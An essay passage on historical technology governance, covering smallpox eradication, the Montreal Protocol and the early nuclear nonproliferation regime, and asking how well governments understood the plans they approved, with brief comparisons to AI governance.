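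The virus therefore had to infect a new person every couple of weeks or die out. This made the plan's mechanism simple, and a single case anywhere would show that the plan hadn't yet worked. It was much less clear how many people the campaign had to vaccinate and whether anyone could reach them.

### Three votes

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed global eradication in 1958 at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states. The Assembly had rejected the idea as unrealistic three years earlier. Zhdanov argued that compulsory vaccination had stopped smallpox across the Soviet Union, a country as large and varied as any, and that the world could do the same within ten years. He also recommended the "Leicester system", an English practice of reporting cases promptly and isolating the patients. This resembled the method that eventually eradicated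 smallpox, but the Soviet delegation left it out of the resolution it put to the Assembly.

The delegates asked the WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, for a study. Drawing partly on questionnaires from 20 countries, he reported in 1959 that successfully vaccinating 80% of a population within four or five years would rid an area of smallpox. Vaccinating all 977 million people in the affected areas, at ten cents each, would cost $97.7 million. The WHO's proposed smallpox budget for 1960 was about $190,000. The Assembly approved eradication unanimously, and nobody remarked on the gap. The resolution set no deadline and did not mention reporting cases or containing outbreaks.

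Not much followed. By the end of 1963 the WHO had received $7,880 in cash donations for smallpox. It was putting its effort into eradicating malaria, which was going badly. A Soviet delegate complained that smallpox was being treated as a "foster child". Several countries did get rid of the disease during these years, including China, but China was not a WHO member and the organisation couldn't confirm the success until 1978.

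The United States joined the eradication effort in 1965 almost by accident. Its aid agency wanted to vaccinate West African children against measles and needed help from the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC agreed on condition that the campaign also cover smallpox, according to *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*. Henderson, then at the CDC, thought poor countries couldn't keep up measles vaccination once the aid stopped, but that smallpox eradication would be permanent.

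Henderson and Arita wrote a fuller plan for the 1966 Assembly. They estimated that the campaign would cost $180 million over ten years, including $48.5 million in foreign aid, by multiplying the number of vaccinations by ten cents. Fenner and colleagues admit that this plan was as speculative as the earlier ones because the WHO knew so little about where smallpox was.

Candau asked for $2.4 million for the first year as a separate item, so that delegates would have to decide whether to fund the eradication effort they kept endorsing. Much of the debate was about how fast the WHO's budget should grow. France and the United States each proposed a smaller total budget, and both proposals failed. Candau's budget then passed by 60 votes to 26, with two votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed. This was the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history.

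Arita later credited Candau with defending the project before the WHO's Executive Board, but right after the vote Candau privately told his regional directors that he doubted eradication was feasible. He had worked in Brazil and knew that nobody could vaccinate 80% of the people in the Amazon. He also feared that a second failure after malaria would ruin the WHO's credibility. That July his senior staff cut the campaign's funding for outside consultants from 23 months of work to three, and restored it only after Henderson threatened to turn down the job of running the campaign.

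Most of the delegates came from health ministries and understood the plan, including its aim and why it should eventually save money. They had far less basis for judging whether it would work, and many privately doubted it. Candau had the best technical objection, and he was right that the 80% target was out of reach in some places. But if he had stopped the plan for that reason, he would have stopped a project that was going to succeed. Ord makes a similar point about the plutonium bomb.

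### Where the 80% came from

There is a standard way to calculate how many people a vaccination campaign must reach. Let R be the number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each case infects only R(1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below one:

R(1 − p) < 1, so p > 1 − 1/R

If R is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Above that level, even people without immunity are fairly safe, because the virus runs out of people to infect before it reaches them. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity.

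The governments had approved an 80% vaccination target that looked like the result of a calculation, but nobody had done one. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, for example, describes Somalia's 80% target as intended to achieve herd immunity. But in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, their chapter on the campaign, Fenner and colleagues call the WHO's 1959 figure arbitrary, with "no scientific basis". The WHO's 1967 handbook for field staff used 80% again, this time because it was about what a well-run campaign could achieve.

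The calculation would have misled them anyway, because it assumes immune people are spread evenly through the population. Suppose 90% of a country is immune but only 50% of one crowded district. With R at 5, each case in that district infects 2.5 others and the outbreak there keeps growing, although the country is well past the threshold.

A 1969 survey in Central Java, Indonesia, found that more than 95% of the province's 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet it recorded over 1,700 smallpox cases that year. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, nearly all the cases were among the 5% whom the vaccinators had missed, a group of more than a million people.

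Reported coverage was also often wrong. Vaccinators in India revaccinated the people who were easiest to reach, some of the vaccine was too weak to work, and some officials invented their figures. The people best qualified to check the plan sat on a WHO expert committee. In 1964 the committee noticed that smallpox persisted in parts of India where the number of vaccinations exceeded 80% of the population, and it responded by raising the target to 100%. It ignored field studies in India that had already shown that true coverage was far below 80%.

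Fenner and colleagues think mass vaccination eliminated smallpox, or would have done so by itself, in South America and most of Africa. They don't think it could have done so in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

### A shortage of vaccine in Nigeria

The 1966 plan already contained the beginnings of a solution. Henderson and Arita wanted every country to report cases from the start, investigate them and vaccinate the people nearby. They wrote that a programme had failed if smallpox was still spreading, whatever share of the population it had vaccinated. This improved on the 1959 resolution because overseers were to judge the campaign by the number of cases.

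But they expected the worst-affected countries to finish mass vaccination in an area before investigating every outbreak there. The 1967 handbook had only seven pages on containing outbreaks, and Fenner and colleagues concede that its writers had never contained one themselves. Some of the advice was copied from an older book and was absurd, such as disinfecting a patient's letters by ironing each page on both sides.

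William Foege, an American doctor working with the CDC, tried the opposite order in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, because he had too little vaccine to do anything else. When he heard of an outbreak, he asked missionaries over their radio network which villages had cases. His team vaccinated people in those villages first, then used the remaining vaccine in places where the virus was likely to spread next, based on where people went to market and had relatives. The outbreak died out, although most people in the area had not been vaccinated.

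Foege later wrote that "we didn't know how to eradicate smallpox" when the effort began. As Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls, the West and Central African campaign switched from mass vaccination to the new method a year and a half after it started. The method came to be known as surveillance and containment, and in its developed form it went like this:

1. Every clinic reports its smallpox cases each week, and reports "none" if it has seen none.
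2. A team visits each reported case and searches for others among the patient's family and neighbours. In Brazil, each reported case led investigators to about 50 more.
3. The team isolates the patient, usually at home, because hospitals were notorious for spreading smallpox.
4. It vaccinates the household and other contacts, and then people living nearby.
5. It asks where the patient caught the disease and who else was exposed, and repeats the process there.

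This works because each person with smallpox caught it from someone else, so cases form chains of infection. With about two weeks between one case and the next, a single chain produces at least 25 to 50 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year has no more than 10 to 20 chains. Breaking 20 chains is a much smaller job than vaccinating 80% of a country, and smallpox spreads slowly enough to give a team time to do it.

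This could begin sooner than the planners had expected. They had assumed that few people in the affected countries were immune, that cases would be scattered everywhere, and that there were too few clinics to report them. Fenner and colleagues say all three assumptions proved wrong in most countries. At least half the population usually had vaccination scars already, cases were clustered in small areas, and even very poor countries had extensive networks of health posts.

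Of 21 countries in West and Central Africa, 17 were free of smallpox within two years of the campaign's start in January 1967. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the new method, because teams were also carrying out mass vaccination in those countries, and Fenner and colleagues themselves estimated that mass vaccination alone might have been enough in most of them.

Another improvement was the bifurcated needle, which has two prongs that hold a drop of vaccine between them. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, it used much less vaccine than the older methods, worked more than 95% of the time, and took only a few minutes to learn. This made it practical for almost anyone to give vaccinations, including a search worker in a remote village. The 1966 plan had counted on jet injectors, machines that could vaccinate a thousand people an hour but were only worth using on crowds. The WHO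 bought many of its first needles in 1967 with money that its South-East Asian office had not spent.

### Convincing India

India was a harder test. More than three-quarters of its people were at least partly immune by the late 1960s, yet smallpox kept spreading. In 1968 an Indian health official, A. R. Rao, stopped it in the southern state of Tamil Nadu by finding and containing outbreaks. He described his success enthusiastically, but the directors in other states didn't adopt his method.

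Resistance was common elsewhere too. Health officials knew how to run vaccination drives and had always measured their work by the number of people vaccinated. The World Health Assembly endorsed a resolution in 1970 asking all countries to investigate and contain every outbreak, but many were slow to comply. In 1972 the WHO's smallpox staff proposed stopping mass vaccination. Fenner and colleagues admit that this was an exaggeration meant to get attention. It was so effective that by 1977 some advisers in Somalia considered it heresy to carry out mass vaccination anywhere, even where it was needed.

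In 1973 Indian and WHO staff began searching whole states village by village, eventually using more than 120,000 health workers. They could cover a state in seven to ten days. After the first search, supervisors reported that workers had visited 90% of the villages, but independent teams found the true figure was less than half. After each later search, the organisers sent separate teams to check a sample of villages, and repeated the search wherever coverage was poor.

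The searches also revealed that the old reports had been so misleading because local health workers were hiding cases. Their superiors treated a case of smallpox as proof of bad vaccination work. The organisers began offering the public a reward for reporting cases. They also learned that smallpox travelled further than they had thought, since 18% of the Indian outbreaks they could trace in 1974 and 1975 had come from another state. India, Bangladesh and Nepal all had their last cases in 1975.

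The method the overseers approved failed at full scale in some of the largest affected countries, and the people in charge took years to accept a better one. Yudkowsky worries about plans that have to work the first time. This plan didn't work the first time, but the project survived because a failed vaccination drive could be followed by another attempt. The delay was still terrible for the people who caught smallpox in the meantime. Foege and Rao had shown that the new method worked in small areas long before India adopted it nationally, which counts in Christiano's favour.

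### What it cost

Foreign aid for the campaign came to about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, twice the forecast. The affected countries spent roughly another $200 million, bringing the total to about $300 million. Henderson and Arita had predicted $180 million, without allowing for inflation. The overrun was small compared with the cost of smallpox itself, which Fenner and colleagues put at more than $1.35 billion in 1967 alone, mostly in lost economic output.

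The WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox, including consultants, and no more than six of them were at its headquarters in Geneva. At times they coordinated as many as 150,000 national workers. Fenner and colleagues reject the popular idea that the campaign was generously funded and run like an army, since the WHO couldn't order any country to do anything.

The smallpox campaign was short of money almost to the end. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson wrote that he couldn't pay for the work there beyond April or May. The campaign contained the last outbreak in Ethiopia that August, but refugees fleeing war had carried the virus into Somalia. The last natural case, on 26 October 1977, was a Somali hospital worker who had not been vaccinated.

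### Proving that it was gone

Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed that every other country was free of smallpox, and a health ministry's assurance wasn't enough to convince them. The WHO therefore waited at least two years after the last known case in each area, then sent a commission of outside scientists, deliberately including sceptics, to look for evidence that the disease had survived.

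Each country had to write a report on its search for cases. Indonesia told its visiting commission in 1974 that the members could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries made the same offer. A commission that wasn't satisfied could ask for more searches. Altogether, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission then reviewed their findings and ordered further studies. In May 1980, the World Health Assembly accepted its conclusion that smallpox had been eradicated.

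This was a much stricter check than anyone had applied to the plan, because the commissions could go and look, whereas the delegates of 1966 had to judge a forecast from poor data. It resembled compliance verification, since outsiders were testing what governments said about their own territory, but it had the advantage that a government that hid smallpox would mainly have been harming its own people.

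### What eradication left open

The commissions certified that smallpox had stopped spreading among people, but laboratories still had the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked in the same building as a laboratory that was studying the virus, and investigators never established for certain how it reached her.

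Most laboratories later destroyed their smallpox samples or handed them over. Two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying them. Some scientists want to keep the virus for research on vaccines and drugs, while others think the risk of an escape outweighs the benefits of that research.

The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication and donated huge quantities of vaccine, was also developing smallpox as a weapon, and continued after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, described this work after moving to the United States in 1992. Ending routine vaccination made such a weapon more dangerous because fewer people were immune each year. The delegates who approved eradication had expected to save money by ending vaccination, but their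 resolutions of 1958 and 1959 dealt only with natural infection.

In 2018 researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. This suggests that smallpox could return even if the last stocks of the virus were destroyed.

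## Did governments understand the ozone problem when they signed the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. When governments signed it on 16 September 1987, they understood the threat in general terms. They didn't know what was causing its most alarming symptom, a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the cuts they accepted were too small to solve the problem. But the treaty also gave them an unusually easy way to make bigger cuts later, and they used it repeatedly.

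### The chemistry

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace dangerous refrigerants. By mid-century, manufacturers were using them in air conditioners, plastics and hairspray, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). CFCs were safe to handle because they hardly react with anything.

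In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out in *Nature* that this stability was also the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which destroys the ozone. It then loses that oxygen to a loose oxygen atom and can react again. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

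In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. The models forecast losses of several per cent over many decades and included only reactions between gases. The American ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA (2026) explains that over Antarctica the chlorine also reacts on cloud particles. A ring of winter winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for these clouds to form, and when sunlight returns in spring the ozone disappears within weeks.

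### What the delegates had in front of them

In September 1987 scientists were still considering three explanations for the hole: chlorine, a change in how air circulated over the pole, and nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity. During the last weeks of the negotiations, a research team was sending aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. The team found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) was high, which pointed strongly to CFCs. They announced this two weeks after the signing.

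Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole mattered to the treaty. In an essay on the treaty's success, the researcher Florian Jehn describes it as the dramatic event that got negotiations moving. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that it had little direct influence on the talks because nobody could yet explain it. Both may be right, since the hole could have frightened the public while delegates argued over forecasts that left it out.

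Those forecasts came from an international assessment published in 1986. It projected that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level, the world would lose about 9% of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century. Nobody had yet firmly established a worldwide loss, so the delegates were relying on a well-understood chemical reaction and on models that had recently failed to predict the largest ozone loss ever observed.

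Governments at least had time to study the problem before they signed. A UN working group of legal and technical experts began drafting a treaty in 1982. Its members couldn't agree on cuts, so they proposed the Vienna Convention, which committed governments only to cooperate and develop further measures. Governments adopted it in 1985. The Stimson Center describes informal workshops before the Montreal negotiations, in which company representatives took part as more than observers. It also describes private talks between difficult delegations and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme.

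The decision on the American position went to President Ronald Reagan, whose cabinet was divided. White House economists had compared the costs of controls with the skin cancer deaths they would prevent, and concluded that the benefits were much larger. Reagan sided with the officials who wanted strong controls.

The governments did well by the definition of an understandable plan. They could say what the treaty was for and why making fewer CFCs would protect ozone, and they knew that rising chlorine in the atmosphere would mean the treaty was failing. But they lacked a good reason to think that the cuts they had chosen were large enough.

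### The arithmetic of a 50% cut

Industrial countries agreed to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries that used little could wait another ten years.

The United States wanted an almost complete phase-out, and the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. The 50% figure was a compromise between them and had no more scientific basis than the WHO's 80% vaccination target.

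A simple calculation shows why it couldn't be enough. Let C be the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere, E the amount emitted each year, and τ the average number of years that a molecule survives. Then the amount changes each year by

E − C/τ

In the late 1980s the atmosphere held about 20 years' worth of emissions of CFC-12, one of the two most common CFCs. A molecule of CFC-12 lasts about 100 years, so about 1% of the total broke down each year, equal to a fifth of a year's emissions. Halving emissions would still have added more than twice as much CFC-12 as broke down. Emissions would have had to fall by 80% just to stop the amount from growing, and by more for it to shrink quickly.

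American officials had already done this calculation more carefully and found that stabilising the main CFCs would take a cut of about 85%. The delegates therefore had good reason to know that the plan they were signing was inadequate. It made sense only as a first step, and Tolba later called the protocol a "start and strengthen" treaty.

### How the treaty worked

To make the cuts enforceable, the delegates needed a way to compare different chemicals. They gave each one an ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which is the damage done by a kilogram of it relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. A country's controlled consumption is then

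Σ ODP × (production + imports − exports)

with one term for each chemical in a group. A hundred tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8, count as 80. Each government could cut whichever chemicals in the group were cheapest to replace, and delegates with no chemistry had a single number to negotiate over.

The treaty requires governments to review the controls at least every four years, after hearing from expert panels on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. According to the Stimson Center, these experts set out options without recommending policy and didn't represent governments or companies. The technology panel recruited people from industry because the newest information about substitutes hadn't reached the journals.

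Governments can then act on what the panels tell them without negotiating a new treaty. They can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which passes by a qualified majority if they can't all agree. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which needs ratification. Members have made six rounds of adjustments and five amendments.

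Governments set up a fund for poorer countries in 1990. It pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and had received $5 billion by November 2023. Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on its committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

### Why it paid to join

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty still benefits from everyone else's cuts. The negotiators therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed out, both in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions changed the problem each government faced, and an invented example shows how.

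Suppose there are ten identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 3 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If k other countries phase them out, a country gets k by staying out and k + 1 − 3, or k − 2, by joining them. Each country is therefore better off by 2 if it stays out, however many others join. But if all ten stay out, each gets 0 instead of the 7 it would get if they all joined.

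Now suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and each side loses 0.5 for every broken trading relationship. Staying out is then worth k − 0.5k. A country that joins loses trade with the 9 − k countries still outside, so joining is worth k − 2 − 0.5(9 − k).

| Other countries that have joined | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, with trade limits | Join, with trade limits |
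|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 |

With trade limits, joining becomes the better choice once seven other countries have joined, and after that no country wants to leave. But if fewer have joined, the limits make joining even less attractive than it would be without them, so such a treaty needs enough members at the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

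The fund lowers the number of other members a country needs before joining is worthwhile. If it covers a poor country's whole cost of 3, that number falls to four. This is roughly what happened with China and India, which had large home markets and had stayed out in 1987. The Stimson Center credits the fund with attracting China. India had worried about depending on rich countries for the new technology.

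Trade limits also have to be credible, since they hurt the countries that impose them. The Protocol's members had a reason to keep the limits, because CFC production could otherwise have moved to non-members. Jehn points out that trade limits are harder to use against climate change, since fossil fuels go into making nearly everything that countries trade.

### The money and the substitutes

The United States hardly needed the threat of lost trade to join. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Making the same cuts alone would still have been worth about $1.4 trillion. The benefits were mostly avoided deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born, so the total depends heavily on how much weight is given to deaths far in the future. Even a tenth of that total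 would have far exceeded the cost. The United States therefore wasn't in the trap described in the example above, and a country that gains even by acting alone can take the lead.

Industry was more reluctant at first. DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for years before it supported international limits in 1986. According to Jehn, the big producers changed their minds only after they had found substitutes, and DuPont then pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. The Stimson Center reverses the order, saying that companies looked for alternatives after they saw that controls were inevitable.

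The second version fits 1987 better. DuPont knew of promising compounds, but none was ready to replace CFCs in most uses. It said developing them would take about five years if there was a market. The treaty's schedule provided that market and gave companies until 1998 to make the deepest cut. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after a scientific panel had found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica.

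So part of the plan relied on technology that didn't exist yet, as did Bush's 1942 report on the atomic bomb. The delegates at Montreal had an easier fallback, since they could have relaxed the schedule if the technology didn't arrive.

### Correcting the plan

Governments made the first big correction to the Protocol less than three years after signing it. In London in 1990, with the cause of the ozone hole now settled, they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 and added controls on HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products but also damage ozone, though less.

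Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the other main replacement, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are greenhouse gases, some thousands of times more powerful than carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the treaty. Few policymakers understood the predicted savings in gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, so scientists restated them as up to half a degree of warming avoided by 2100, and supporters repeated that figure constantly. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives the 2022 estimate as 0.3–0.5°C.

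Governments adopted the change in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, and 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw materials for other products, because its members mistakenly assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Governments discussed the exemption in 2025 and put off a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

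In all these cases, scientists found the error by measuring the atmosphere or recalculating the effects, and they could report it at the regular meetings. The original cuts failed, but ozone loss builds up over decades, so governments had time to try again.

### The CFC-11 that shouldn't have been there

The treaty relies mostly on governments' own reports to verify compliance. Each government submits yearly figures, and a ten-member committee follows up on problems, usually by offering help or naming the offender. No inspectors have the right to search factories.

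By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make plastic foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, found evidence of illegal production and use in China. In 2019 another team, led by Matthew Rigby, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

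Air measurements thus revealed a violation that the official reports had missed, and the violation largely stopped. It had gone on for about five years before anyone reported it publicly. Finding the source depended on having stations downwind, and nobody traced the rest of the rise to a particular country. An equally large source in a region without stations might never have been located.

Governments haven't done much to close that gap. When they met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations but couldn't agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty's meetings. They also considered HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured level in the atmosphere doesn't match the emissions countries report, and agreed to encourage members to share data voluntarily. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network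 shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had warned two months earlier that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing.

At the same meeting, the members agreed on a 2027–2029 budget of $695 million for the fund, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The treaty's technology and economics panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The members regularly hear expert advice, but they can provide less money than it recommends.

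### Is the ozone layer recovering?

According to the Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Since about 2000, the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

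NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that spacecraft debris and leaks of raw materials could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. An official who judged the treaty by the latest hole would have changed their mind within a year. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere is a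 much better measure.

### An easy target

Only about 15 companies made CFCs when concern about the ozone hole began. CFCs were a small part of the big producers' business, and those producers could expect to sell the replacements. Governments also had an agreed measure of each chemical's harm, its ozone-depletion potential. It is much less clear whether AI has such a measure or any substitute for one. Jehn notes that Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union still opposed controls at first because they were major producers.

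The public also found the problem easy to grasp. Jehn cites a study by the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who argued that people already knew about protective shields from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, so a hole in one needed little explanation. This understanding helped create pressure for a treaty and persuaded shoppers to give up spray cans, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide between a 50% cut and an 85% one.

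The politics were less favourable for methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil and that also destroys ozone. American farmers lobbied to keep it and won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", a phrase vague enough to delay the phase-out by years. Research had already indicated that there would be no such disruption, and there wasn't. Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from agriculture and also damages ozone, remains outside the treaty. Expert panels and ozone scores were available for both gases, but this time farmers would have to change, and they had a strong lobby.

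## Did states know what they were agreeing to in the nuclear nonproliferation regime, and did it work?

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the collection of treaties, inspections and export controls that governments use to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, centred on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The governments that signed the treaty understood the bargain, but they hadn't yet agreed what inspectors would be allowed to see. The inspections they later designed missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s, but scholars disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty.

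### The plan that failed first

The United States tried something much more ambitious in 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a small board to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the board. Oppenheimer, one of its members, taught the others the physics.

The board saw that inspection alone would be weak. A country may have an enrichment plant for power or for bombs, and an inspector can't tell which. The board therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would alert everyone else long before it had an arsenal.

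An official who knew no physics could follow this plan and say what would show that it was failing. But it contained a technical mistake. The board hoped to "denature" bomb material by mixing in other forms of the same element, which works for uranium but not for plutonium.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the board's version had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Under Baruch's version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005).

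The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs banned and destroyed before controls were set up. According to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, the plan would have required Moscow to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the Americans would eventually disarm. Negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952.

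Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this history that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be shallow and cynical. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, such a radical idea became official policy because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and international politics was already in crisis. The Baruch Plan failed because each government understood quite well what it would be giving up, and to whom.

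### The bargain of 1968

The NPT required much less. It has eleven short articles and divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| | Gives up or promises | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear-weapon states | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them; to negotiate in good faith on disarmament | To keep their weapons for now, with fewer new rivals |
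| All other members | Never to make or acquire nuclear weapons; to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material | Access to civilian nuclear technology, and the same promise from their neighbours |

A member can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

A foreign minister could read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in half an hour and explain how it was supposed to work. But the joint draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 left the article on inspections blank. The final text only required members to negotiate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. More than 40 states had ratified the treaty by the time it took effect in March 1970, but the committee that decided what inspectors could see didn't finish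 until 1971.

West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and worried that foreign inspectors would learn their commercial secrets. They ratified only after they knew the inspection rules, in 1975 and 1976. Most other governments had little nuclear material to inspect, so they lost nothing by signing early, but they had little basis for judging whether the inspections would detect cheating.

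They also didn't know that Washington had privately told Moscow it read the treaty as allowing American bombs to stay at bases in allied countries, as long as Americans controlled them. Washington published this interpretation in July 1968, just after the treaty opened for signature.

The signatories only partly understood the plan. They knew its aim, how it was supposed to work, and that a nuclear test by a member would mean it had failed, but they didn't yet know what would warn them before such a test.

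### How inspectors notice missing plutonium

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are a chokepoint, a scarce input that governments can use to control a technology, and some writers hope that advanced AI chips could be another. The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, verify compliance much as an audit checks a bank's accounts. The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

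For each plant and each period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should have 130 kg left. Inspectors weigh and sample the stock and find 121 kg, so 9 kg is missing. Scales and samples are never perfect, so a small difference appears every year. But if the errors at this plant are typically about 2 kg, a 9 kg gap is four and a half times the usual error, and the agency will demand an explanation.

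The method gets weaker as plants get larger. A commercial plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals to check that nobody has moved the material between counts. If they lose this "continuity of knowledge", they have to count everything again.

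Auditing cannot find material that a government never recorded. The 1971 rules gave the agency some authority to look for undeclared material, but in practice inspectors checked what was at the sites governments had declared.

### Repairs after each failure

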